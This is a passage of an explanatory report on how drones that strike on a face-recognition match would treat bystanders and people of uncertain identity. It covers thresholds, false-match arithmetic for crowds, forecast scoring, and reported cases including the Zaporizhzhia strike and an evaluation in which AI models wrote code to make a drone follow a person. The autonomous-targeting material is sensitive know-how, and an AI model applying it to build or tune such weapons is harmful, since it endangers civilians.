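# Predicting how face-recognition weapons would treat bystanders and people of uncertain identity

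## How face recognition could direct a weapon

Face recognition is the automated comparison of pictures of faces to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border posts use it to check travellers against their passports, and some police forces use it to look for wanted people in crowds. In war, Ukraine has used it to identify dead soldiers and prisoners of war. The United States and its partners made wide use of biometrics (the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour, including their faces) in Iraq and Afghanistan, as Zwanenburg recounts in *Legal Issues Arising From the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics* (2026). A drone with a camera, a small computer and a stored record of someone's face could use face recognition to search a street for that person and strike when it found a match, without anyone checking the match first.

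Could the people who launch such a drone predict what it would do when other people are on the street? One passerby may look like the target, another may have a scarf over half his face, and a third may be standing beside the target when the charge goes off. All three are bystanders, meaning people who are not the intended target, whether the software wrongly matches them or they are only nearby. The man in the scarf also has an ambiguous identity, because he can't be identified with confidence from the image. Resemblance and poor pictures cause the same problem.

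### From a camera image to a match

Before launch, somebody supplies a picture of the person sought, a step called enrolment. Zwanenburg notes that a military can enrol a person directly or with a sensor at a distance, so the picture may be anything from a posed portrait to a frame of shaky video. The software turns the picture into a record and stores it in a watchlist, which may hold one face or many thousands. A mistake in enrolment affects every later step. If an analyst attaches the wrong name to a photograph, the system will find the wrong person even if it matches faces perfectly.

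Once the weapon is searching, the software first has to detect faces, which means finding any faces in each video frame. If it misses a face, it leaves that person out of the comparison. It then crops and straightens each face it finds and passes it to a neural network, a program that learns its rules from examples. The network converts the face into a list of numbers, often several hundred. During training, engineers adjust the network until two pictures of the same person produce lists that are close together and pictures of different people produce lists that are far apart. No single number stands for a feature such as the width of a nose or the colour of an eye, and the list is useful only in comparison with another list.

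The comparison yields a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions. For a face seen *a* and a watchlist record *b*,

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which comes to 1 when the arrows point the same way and lies near 0 when they have little to do with each other. The designers or the operator (the person or command team that decides to launch the weapon and sets its limits) fix a threshold beforehand. If s reaches the threshold, the system declares a match, and that declaration is an alert. Some systems also have a way to abstain: if the face is too small, too dark or too far turned away, they declare nothing.

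A similarity score measures how alike two faces are. A score of 0.9 does not mean there is a 90 percent chance that the two pictures show the same person, because that chance also depends on who is in front of the camera. Suppose a watchlist contains one man, and he left town yesterday. Every match the system declares in that town today is false, whether it scores 0.7 or 0.95.

Zwanenburg separates two ways of using such a comparison. Verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks a person against his own stored record, as a phone does when its owner picks it up. Identification, or one-to-many comparison, searches all the records in a database for one that matches. A weapon sent after a single named person is in practice carrying out a search, even though its watchlist holds only one face. Someone unlocking a phone claims to be its owner and usually is, but nobody in the street has claimed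 to be the man on the watchlist. The weapon has to compare face after face with his record, and nearly all of those faces belong to other people. A longer watchlist widens the search, because the system compares each face with every record on the list.

### Two errors and one threshold

The system can make a false match, where it matches two different people, or a missed match, where it fails to match a listed person who is in view. Engineers measure false matches by the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that end in a match.

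Both errors depend on the threshold, and they pull against each other. Pictures of one person do not always score high against each other. Zwanenburg lists some of the reasons: the limits of the sensor, ageing, the way the person faces the device, changes in the surroundings. Pictures of different people do not always score low, since some people look alike. The two sets of scores therefore overlap, and any threshold cuts through the overlap somewhere. With t for the threshold,

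false match rate = the probability that s ≥ t when the two people differ

missed match rate = the probability that s < t when they are the same person

Raise t and fewer pairs of strangers reach it, but fewer true pairs do as well.

Raising the threshold for declaring a match reduces false matches but increases misses. As an invented example, suppose a system makes 10,000 comparisons between strangers and 100 comparisons of a listed man with his own record. At a threshold of 0.5, it might declare 100 false matches and miss the man 3 times. At 0.7, it might declare one false match and miss him 20 times. The right threshold depends on how many misses are as bad as one false match, which a person has to decide by judging the consequences because the software cannot. Better software increases the difference between strangers' scores and the scores people get against their own records, so reducing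 false matches causes fewer additional misses. Bad light and distance shrink that difference, mostly by lowering the scores people get against their own records.

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a US rights group, used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with a collection of arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon answered that the group had used a threshold of 80 percent, while the company advised police to use 95. Both sides had a point, because the same product can perform acceptably or badly depending on the threshold, and a customer may leave it at the default. No armed force is publicly known to have said what threshold it would require on a battlefield.

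The consequences of an error depend on how face recognition is used. A phone that fails to recognize its owner makes him type a code, but a weapon that declares a false match attacks a person nobody meant to attack. It is therefore sensible to set a weapon's threshold very high and accept more misses, though misses can also endanger bystanders. A drone that fails to recognize its intended target may go on searching, and each further face it compares is another chance of a false match. An operator whose drones keep failing to find their targets also has a reason to lower the threshold. That pressure will be strongest in poor light and at long range, when the scores are least reliable.

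### When a match sets off an attack

The effect of an alert depends on how people have set up the system. In one arrangement, the software only suggests a match, and a person compares the two faces on a screen, considers any other information they have and decides whether to attack. In another, the alert itself starts the attack.

Only the second arrangement makes an autonomous weapon, one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in the law of war, defines the term in much the same way and says the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The US military's Directive 3000.09 also has nearly the same definition, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*,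 though a presidential memorandum of June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

A weapon guided by face recognition is autonomous under this definition, even with a single face on its watchlist. The operator chooses an identity, but the software determines which person in the street matches it after he has released the weapon. He therefore doesn't know whom the weapon will hit, and a false match can make it hit the wrong person.

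Many drones now in use don't select their own targets. In what soldiers in Ukraine call last-mile autonomy, an operator finds and designates a target, and software stays locked onto it for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Hindustan Times reports that both sides use this routinely, and that Ukraine's defence ministry counted ten times as many successful AI-guided strikes in September 2026 as at the start of the year, while maintaining that a human decides to use the technology. Such a drone may look identical to an autonomous one, with the same camera and computer. A drone with face recognition could likewise be used either way. A human selects the target if an operator picks a man out of the video and has the drone track him by his face, but the software selects the target if the same drone is given a photograph and a district to search.

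After a correct match, the weapon still has to track the person who set off the alert while he turns his head or walks behind others, and it may lose track of his face as it approaches. When the charge explodes, it harms anyone within range, so a system that recognises its target perfectly could still kill the people around him.

Three rules of the law of armed conflict apply here. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at people he may lawfully attack at that moment, who are generally enemy fighters and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. The rule of precautions requires him to do everything feasible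 to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful or the harm excessive. A false match is primarily a problem of distinction and precautions, while harm to a neighbour caught in the blast is a problem of proportionality. Lawyers disagree about how sure the attacker must be before he strikes.

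These rules apply to all weapons. As of October 2026, no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons, according to Hindustan Times, after 12 years of discussion in Geneva. The 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-hosted agreement that restricts or bans weapons deemed excessively injurious or indiscriminate, planned to discuss in November whether to start negotiating binding rules.

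### What is publicly known to exist

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly documented an attack triggered by a face match alone. The parts of such a weapon exist, and several reported cases come close in some respect. How each one comes close matters, because later accounts have tended to blur the differences.

The nearest thing to an official programme is a US Air Force contract with RealNetworks, a Seattle company that sells a face-recognition product called SAFR. The contract came to wide notice in 2023, and Gizmodo put its value at $729,056. TechSpot's *USAF begins implementing facial recognition on some of its drone fleet* dates the award to 2021 and its completion to the end of 2022. Vice's *US Military Signs Contract to Put Facial Recognition on Drones* quotes the contract's plan to adapt the software to a small autonomous drone for special operations and for "intelligence,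 surveillance, and target acquisition". Target acquisition means finding and locating something so that a weapon can engage it. Biometric Update's *US military says it can put facial recognition into robot drones* quotes a further aim, to allow "real-time autonomous response by the robot".

That last phrase is vague, since hovering over a person is a response, and so is sending his position to a soldier. Gizmodo notes that drones of this small type do not usually carry weapons, and TechSpot reports that the company's own suggested uses include rescue and guarding a perimeter. The contract is good evidence that the US military wanted face recognition on board a drone and paid for it, but it is no evidence of an armed version. TechSpot also gives the software's accuracy as 98.85 percent, but a single accuracy figure does not separate false matches from missed ones. Without the match threshold,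 the distance and the quality of the pictures, an operator could not use the figure to predict how the software would perform on a particular street.

The case people cite most often is from Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the country's arms embargo, described an offensive that began on 27 March 2020, in which forces allied to the Tripoli government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It reported that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down and engaged supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it finds a target to dive at. The Panel added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

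Readers have inferred more from these sentences than they state. The word "or" leaves it unclear which kind of aircraft made any given attack. The Kargu-2 can also fly under manual control, as KPBS (2021) pointed out, so its presence on the battlefield does not show how it was used. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) observed that the Panel had not specified whether anyone died. The Panel's account of the fighting also does not mention face recognition, but when Biometric Update retold the episode two years later, it added that the drones "allegedly also had facial recognition software". The ability to attack without a data link is a serious matter, but it does not imply face recognition, since software can find a convoy of trucks without recognising anyone in it.

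Cheap equipment can now handle the recognition part. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the research firm Andon Labs published a test of whether publicly available AI models could, on their own, write software that makes a small drone find and follow a particular person in an office. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports on 15 models from three developers. The best, Claude Fable 5, followed the person more closely than the reference software, which people at Andon Labs had written with AI help. But it could not get the drone from room to room, and once flew it into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* instead describes a drone flying through doorways after its target. The accounts probably differ because the complete run in *Project Pilot* used the reference software, not software that a model wrote on its own.

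The gap may already have narrowed. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September, El Colombiano's *El increíble alcance del GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Andon Labs had combined a drone with AI to find, identify and follow specific people. None of these drones carried a weapon. Anthropic also acknowledges that its own test was limited to slow flight on one office floor with few people, and included no outdoor crowds. With so few strangers in view, such a test can reveal little about false matches. It does suggest that making a drone follow a face now takes much less skill and money, and that a smaller share of the people who might build one will have access to a military's testing.

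Software reportedly selected the target in a strike that killed civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reconstructs the strike in the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, using wreckage and interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone experts. Russian operators sent a small fixed-wing drone towards a petrol station. Near the station, its software picked the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed. According to Hindustan Times, it struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The strike killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

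The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, though most of it comes through one side in the war. The drones used in these attacks had cameras but no antennas that would have let a pilot steer them. Investigators recovered minicomputers from the debris, and Nvidia, which makes them, confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs. The minicomputers alone would show only that the drones could run autonomous targeting software. The code is stronger evidence because it listed the types of object the drone was to attack. Ukrainian officials say they could read it because it was unencrypted. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

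The drone in Zaporizhzhia searched for objects, not faces. Software that recognises propane tanks only has to identify a type of object, so any propane tank is a correct match. Face recognition has to distinguish one person from everyone else, including people who look very similar. The Zaporizhzhia case therefore gives no evidence about how often a weapon would mistake one person for another. The three people who died were not misidentified, but were close to where a badly aimed charge went off. A weapon guided by faces could also kill people this way, in addition to any harm caused by false matches.

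An earlier case involved even less recognition. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) relies on the account of a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who described a test two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the front-line town of Chasiv Yar and says it is still unconfirmed. If the test happened as described, the operators set only the area, and anyone inside it was a target regardless of identity.

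The absence of a documented face-triggered attack is some evidence that none has happened, but not strong evidence. A drone that kills one man in a street looks the same to a witness whether a pilot steered it, software kept it on a target the pilot had chosen, or a face-similarity score above a threshold triggered the attack. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could tell the difference because the computers survived and their contents were readable. They would have had to guess if the computers had been encrypted or had burned.

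## What it means to predict a weapon's behaviour

A drone's operator has to know before launch where it will strike. Investigators who recover the drone's computer can sometimes work out why it struck where it did, but even a good explanation does not show that anyone could have foreseen the strike. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a general theory of forecasting AI systems, gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel. Engineers may be able to explain the failure later, but the customer needed someone to anticipate it.

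### Predictability, reliability and understanding

Predictability is how well the operator can foresee what a system will do in given circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" This definition covers wrong outcomes as well as right ones. Reliability is how consistently the system does what it is meant to do. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021), an article on AI weapons and the law of armed conflict, uses an engineering definition of reliability as the probability that a system will perform satisfactorily for a given period under specified operating conditions.

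A drone whose camera fails whenever the temperature drops below freezing is unreliable in winter, but an operator who knows about the fault can predict the failure and leave the drone in its box. Some writers would still not call the drone predictable, because they count success as part of predictability. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from a think tank on the ethics of technology, defines a predictable weapon as one that behaves as anticipated and so achieves what its users intended. Under that definition, known and unknown faults both make a weapon unpredictable, even though an operator can work around only the ones he knows about. The same article points out that predictability comes in degrees, which people can in theory express as probabilities.

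*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates two demands on military AI systems. They should be predictable, meaning that they do what people expect, and understandable, meaning that they do so for intelligible reasons. A system can meet either demand without the other. Meteorologists understand how lightning forms but can't say which tree it will hit, while most people can predict that a dog will chase a cat without knowing anything about the dog's brain.

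Kwik and Van Engers call a system opaque when observers can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow how it connects them. The neural network that turns a face into several hundred numbers is opaque in this sense. They expect a commander in the field to have a reasonable grasp of how the weapon will behave in the situation in front of him, but not to trace the network's workings. They suggest that knowing how inputs affect behaviour is probably enough. A chart of how often the software mistakes one stranger for another at 50 metres at dusk would help him more than a diagram of the network.

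A weapon's inner workings still matter, because nobody can test it in every circumstance. If engineers discover that a network relies heavily on the area around the eyes, they can warn users about sunglasses before anyone tests the system with them. Kwik and Van Engers want designers to make systems easier to interpret during development and to tell commanders about the weaknesses they find. They cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war. Its developers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so its operators did not know about faults they could have guarded against.

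Predictability also depends on who is predicting and where the weapon is used. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, stress that neither predictability nor understandability is a fixed quality that can be measured once and for all. A drone's engineers may be able to predict what it will do over an empty road, while a sergeant who has had it for a week cannot predict what it will do over a market.

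More recent writing has refined some of these terms. Zwanenburg distinguishes accuracy (how often a system produces correct output), robustness (whether it performs as well outside the laboratory) and reliability (the absence of failures over time in specified conditions). Robustness bears most directly on forecasting, because a laboratory error rate is a good forecast for a street only if the system performs as well there. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, instead groups predictability, reliability and understandability as dimensions of transparency. This grouping may suit a debate about what governments should disclose, but openness does not by itself make a weapon predictable. If a program picked its targets at random, for example, publishing all its code would not let anyone predict whom it would target.

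### Three imagined weapons

Two systems with the same error rate can differ greatly in how predictable their errors are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5 percent. One car does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can check the map or the weather before deciding whether to get in. For two more cars, the passenger would have to check both. The last two fail in ways the passenger could not easily predict from the road and the weather.

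Three imagined drones, each searching for one man by his face, differ in a similar way.

The lottery drone has a one in 100,000 chance of declaring a match whenever it sees a stranger, whatever the stranger looks like. Long testing has confirmed this rate. Its operator can predict roughly how many false matches will occur among millions of faces, but not who the victims will be, because a woman of seventy is as likely to be falsely matched as the target's brother. More data or a better computer would not help, because the errors come from chance in the process itself. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty.

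The twin drone's only error is that it always mistakes the target's identical twin for the target. If the operator knows that the twin lives in the capital, he can predict every false match. There will be none in any other town, and in the capital the drone will attack whichever brother it sees first. He can avoid false matches by keeping the drone out of the capital. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which forecasters expect a system to work. But an operator who has never heard of the twin will forecast no errors anywhere, and he may be wrong in the capital.

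The scrambler drone follows fixed rules with no element of chance, so it always gives the same result for the same image. But a shadow moving across a cheek can change the result, and nobody has found a pattern in these changes. In principle someone could predict the result perfectly, but in practice the only way to do so is to run a copy of the software on the image, which doesn't exist until the drone is over the street. Engineers can still measure how often the drone errs in tests, and the operator can use that rate as he would for the lottery drone, provided the test images resemble the images the drone will capture.

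After a wrongful attack, investigators could reproduce the scrambler drone's mistake by running its saved video through a copy of the software. The same test on the lottery drone would almost certainly not reproduce its error. Being able to repeat a result is useful to investigators, but it did not help the operator foresee the mistake.

A real face-recognition network partly resembles both the scrambler drone and the twin drone. Once engineers have trained and frozen the network, it follows fixed rules that are too complex for anyone to work through in their head. Some of its errors also follow patterns that an operator could learn, such as confusing close relatives. Kwik and Van Engers point out that a weapon becomes less predictable if it keeps learning in the field, or if its makers add randomness to stop an enemy from exploiting patterns in its behaviour.

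### One face, one attack, one mission, one campaign

An operator might want to know whether the system will match a given face, whom an attack will hit, whether a mission will harm anyone it shouldn't, or how many wrongful attacks to expect over a campaign. A forecast that answers one of these questions very well can be useless for another.

Suppose that each lottery drone passes 1,000 strangers before it reaches its target, and that a mission sends out ten drones after ten different men. The chance of a false match is then:

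- 1 in 100,000 for any one stranger;
- about 1 in 100 that a given drone attacks a stranger instead of its target;
- about 1 in 10 that at least one of the ten drones on a mission does so.

In a campaign of 1,000 such missions, about 100 of the 10,000 drones would attack the wrong person. If the errors are independent, the total would fall between about 80 and 120 in 19 campaigns out of 20. A general could use that range to plan a campaign, but an officer launching a single mission would know only that it will probably end without a wrong attack, and couldn't predict who would be hit if one occurred.

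With the twin drone, by contrast, individual mistakes are easier to predict than their total number. An officer who knows the target's family can say exactly whose face will cause a false match, but his headquarters can't estimate the number of wrongful attacks in the campaign without knowing how many targets have twins and where those twins live.

Predicting whom an attack will hit also means predicting who will be near the target, which a forecast of false matches does not cover.

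The campaign figure for the lottery drone is steady because its errors are independent, but drones that run the same software have the same faults. If a bad update made false matches ten times as likely on every drone, wrongful attacks would rise from about 100 to almost 1,000, and flying more drones would not average out the fault.

The Israeli military used Lavender, which is not itself a face-recognition system, to recommend suspected militants in Gaza as targets. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, recounts reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call that the system was 90 percent accurate "in general" and produced at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks of the war. If that rate held throughout, about 3,700 of those recommendations were wrong. The rate describes the campaign as a whole, and an officer looking at one name would have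 learned from it only that the name had a one in ten chance of being a mistake. Andersin cautions that the reports are difficult to verify.

Separating the levels also helps with what Spazian and colleagues call the "known unknowns" paradox. It may be impossible to hold someone responsible for a technical failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated. Yet all autonomous systems eventually fail, so everyone can anticipate some harm. Both statements can be true if the harm is foreseeable over a campaign but not in a particular attack, though lawyers still have to settle which level matters.

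Unlike the lottery drone's operator, a real operator may not know the weapon's error rate. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, warns that autonomous systems can't always be expected to perform in the field as they did in testing, because of problems with data. For example, the light, dust or faces in the field may have been rare in the test pictures. Even the forecast for the whole campaign could then be badly wrong.

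### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events he gives a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. He also needs to tell risky scenes from safe ones, which calibration does not guarantee.

Imagine that three officers forecast the chance that each of 100 missions will end in an attack on the wrong person, and that 10 of the missions do. Ana gives every mission a 10 percent chance. Ben gives 40 percent to 20 missions over busy markets, and 8 of those go wrong. He gives 2.5 percent to the other 80, and 2 of those go wrong. Carla singles out the same 20 missions but gives them 60 percent and the rest 20 percent.

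Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help a commander decide which missions to cancel. Cancelling the 20 missions he rates riskiest would prevent 8 of the 10 wrongful attacks. Carla's forecasts would lead the commander to cancel the same missions, but her percentages are far too high and add up to 28 expected wrongful attacks instead of 10. That would mislead a commander weighing the expected harm against the military advantage.

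The Brier score combines calibration and the ability to separate cases in one number. If *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = the average of (p − o)²

and a lower score is better. Ben scores 0.0675, Ana 0.09 and Carla 0.10. Carla comes last even though her forecasts are better than Ana's for choosing between missions, so a commander should look at calibration and sorting separately as well as at the total.

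Chance sets a limit on how low the score can go. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The best possible forecast is 70 percent on every toss, and it still scores 0.21 on average. The paper defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected score that any forecaster could achieve from a given set of methods and a given budget:

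unpredictability = the minimum, over the available forecasters, of the expected score

Under this definition, the same weapon can be more predictable for a well-equipped laboratory than for a soldier using a rule of thumb. The measure also doesn't account for how well the weapon performs. A drone that always attacked the wrong person would have an unpredictability of zero, so the paper recommends that developers weigh predictability against performance.

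When errors are rare, a bad forecast can still score well. Someone who gave every stranger a zero chance of being matched by the lottery drone would score 0.00001, which is almost perfect, despite failing to predict any of its false matches. Checking a forecast of one in 100,000 therefore takes trials with a very large number of faces.

### Can people foretell a machine's mistakes?

Researchers have tested this mainly with software that answers questions about pictures or names the objects in them. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, recruited 280 online workers and gave each 100 pictures with a single question, such as "Is it raining?" In one task, the workers predicted whether the software would answer correctly. They practised on 50 pictures, then took a test on the other 50. During practice, some learned after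 each guess whether the software had been right.

Someone who always predicted that the software would answer correctly would have been right 58.29 percent of the time. Workers without feedback did only slightly better, at 62.66 percent. Feedback raised the average by 13.09 percentage points, to nearly 76 percent. In a harder task, where workers had to predict the software's exact answer, feedback raised their success rate from 21.27 to 51.11 percent. They had noticed some patterns in its behaviour, for example that it was bad at counting people and based its answers on the general look of the scene.

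Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave some workers explanations of the software's answers, showing either how confident it was in its top five or which parts of the picture had influenced it. None of these explanations made a statistically significant difference. Later results are mixed. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports that explanations helped people predict when such software would answer wrongly. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis whose experiments drew on 1,150 online participants, people studied five examples of an image classifier's decisions and then predicted its output on seven new pictures. Their predictions were worse with uninformative explanations than with none. On this evidence, an army would do better to let operators practise predicting the system's real outputs than to rely on a display that explains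 each match.

Practice may help much less with face recognition, though. The question-answering software was wrong about four times in ten, so 50 pictures gave the workers plenty of errors to learn from. If a face-recognition system has a false match rate of one in 100,000, a trainee who watches 50 comparisons between strangers will almost certainly see no false match. Instructors could show trainees a collection of errors, but the trainees would then need some other way to learn how rare those errors are.

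Recent evidence suggests that how hard an operator finds a face to recognise is a poor guide to whether the weapon will misidentify it. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI models on pictures of objects under 65 conditions of distortion, including blur and altered contrast. People tended to fail on the same pictures as other people, and the models' failures generally overlapped less with theirs. When a person and a model both got a mildly distorted picture wrong, several models gave wrong answers that resembled people's almost as closely as people's resembled each other's. The agreement was weaker on which pictures caused errors, which is what an operator mainly needs to know. Whether the same holds for faces is an open question.

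Experiments with faces have mostly measured how well people match faces themselves. For *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (2023), 60 volunteers judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person and rated their certainty. Their certainty had a correlation of 0.44 with their accuracy, where 1 would be perfect, so they had a moderate sense of when they were likely to be wrong. They did not have to predict the software's errors. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) concerns people who check matches the software has already declared, which is also a different task from forecasting.

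None of these experiments tested military operators, and none asked anyone to predict before a launch which bystanders a face-recognition system would wrongly match. Soldiers might do better than online workers because they would train for longer and know the equipment, or worse if they were tired, under fire or used to the system being right.

Software can do some of the forecasting. *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* (2015) describes attempts to estimate how well a face recogniser will perform on a picture from the picture's quality, partly because vendors' error figures usually assume ideal conditions. Police could use such estimates to choose the best frames from a security camera. On a drone, a low estimate could make the system abstain. But the software can't rate a picture until the camera has taken it, which is after the operator has launched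 the drone. When he decides whether to launch, he has only the weather, a map, and a guess at how many people will be on the street.

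## False matches in a crowd

That guess matters because each stranger who passes the camera is another chance of a false match. Software that almost never errs on one face can err regularly on a crowd. If n strangers pass, the watchlist holds w records and the false match rate is f, the system makes n × w comparisons, and

expected number of false matches = n × w × f

Suppose 5,000 strangers pass a camera whose software has a false match rate of one in a million. With one record on the watchlist, the expected number of false matches is 0.005, or one in every 200 such crowds. With 1,000 records, the same software would produce an average of 5 false matches per crowd.

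Testers also scale false alerts in proportion to the size of the watchlist. For *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran a commercial system on video of 401 volunteers walking through shopping crowds in London and Cardiff. The system compared their faces with about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, far more than a police watchlist holds. The laboratory then divided the false alert rate (the share of faces seen that set off a wrong alert) by ten to estimate the rate for a list of 18,000.

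Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 on that product's scale cut the estimated false alert rate from 1 in 830 faces to 1 in 20,000. The product still spotted 87 percent of listed people, down from 94 percent. British police guidance suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 for most operations. At 1 in 1,000, a crowd of 5,000 would produce about five false alerts.

The multiplication strictly holds only for software that compares a face with each record separately. Not all software does this, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, from a series of tests by the US standards institute NIST. Some products also adjust their scores to the length of the list. An operator using one of these products would need a false alert rate measured with a list like their own.

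The chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^(n × w), or roughly 1 − e^(−n × w × f)

When the expected number of false matches is small, it almost equals the chance of at least one. At a false match rate of one in ten thousand, with one record and 5,000 strangers, the expected number is 0.5, but the chance of at least one is 39 percent. The chance is below 50 percent because some crowds produce two or more false matches.

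This second formula assumes that errors are independent, but in the laboratory's test they weren't. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times, and at a threshold of 55 all seven false alerts came from three people. Someone mistaken for a listed person once will probably be mistaken for him again a minute later. This clustering doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it concentrates them in fewer crowds and gives a few people a far higher risk than the average. A drone that circles one street for an hour may see few new faces, and if one bystander there looks like a listed person, the drone will have repeated chances to attack that bystander.

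### Whether the target is there

An alert can be right only if the target is in the crowd. Let p be the probability that he is there and h the probability that the system spots him if he is. Over many missions,

share of alerts that are right = (p × h) / (p × h + n × w × f)

In this example, which uses invented rates, a weapon looks for one target among 5,000 passers-by and has a 90 percent chance of spotting him if he is present.

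| False match rate | Expected false matches | Right alerts if p = 0.1 | Right alerts if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.005 | 95% | 99% |
| One in ten thousand | 0.5 | 15% | 62% |

About 15 percent of alerts are right because a mission produces an average of 0.09 right alerts and 0.5 wrong ones. If the target is absent, like the man who had left town, p is zero and every alert is wrong.

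A police camera keeps scanning after an alert, but a drone that dives at the first match attacks only once. Suppose the target, if present, is equally likely to pass at any point in the stream of people. If m is the expected number of false matches, the chance that no stranger sets off an alert before the target passes is (1 − e^(−m)) / m, or 79 percent when m is 0.5. At a false match rate of one in ten thousand, 72 percent of the drone's attacks would hit the target if he was probably there (p = 0.9), and 16 percent if he probably wasn't (p = 0.1). These figures are a little higher than the shares of alerts that would be correct, because a correct match ends the search before more strangers pass.

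The chance that a mission ends in an attack on a stranger is 25 percent when the target is probably there and 38 percent when he probably isn't. Good intelligence about his whereabouts therefore improves the odds that the person attacked is the target much more than it protects passers-by. A lower false match rate protects them far better, and at one in a million the chance of an attack on a stranger is at most half a percent in both cases.

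The software can't supply p, so it has to come from an informant, an intercepted call or a pattern of past movements, any of which may be out of date. At the higher false match rate, an officer who puts p at 0.9 when it is really 0.1 will expect 62 percent of alerts to be right, but only 15 percent will be.

Two British police trials come close to a controlled comparison. British Transport Police (2026) began using live face recognition at London railway stations in February, choosing places where its data suggested serious offenders were likely to pass. According to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, the force scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments and got one alert, which was false.

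The Metropolitan Police mounted cameras at two points on the high street in Croydon, south London (*Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*). Statewatch reports that they scanned almost half a million faces and produced one false alert (*England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*). According to LBC, the cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026 (*Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*, 2026).

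The two trials scanned about the same number of faces, and each made one known error. The transport police's only alert was wrong, while in Croydon fewer than 1 in 100 alerts were wrong, if each arrest began with a correct alert. One error in each trial is too few to prove that the underlying error rates were equal, and the system may have missed some wanted people at the stations. The most likely explanation for the difference is that far more wanted people passed the Croydon cameras, although the transport police had expected to find them at the stations too.

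LBC reports that the UK government announced a law in November 2026 that would allow police to use face recognition only where officers believe wanted people could be present. Such a rule should raise the share of alerts that are correct, but it would not lower each passer-by's risk of a false match.

### What police cameras have recorded

No armed force is known to publish figures for face matches in crowds, but several police forces do. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers September 2024 to September 2025, when the force scanned 3,147,436 faces. The UK Parliament's science and technology office, POST, reports that these scans produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were true and ten were false.

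The Metropolitan Police also publishes a log of individual deployments, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Its rows from 6 January to 16 October add up to about 4.65 million faces and 17 confirmed false alerts. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives final totals for a trial that ended on 31 October. The fourth set of figures comes from adding up the entries in Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), which runs from October 2025 to 22 August 2026.

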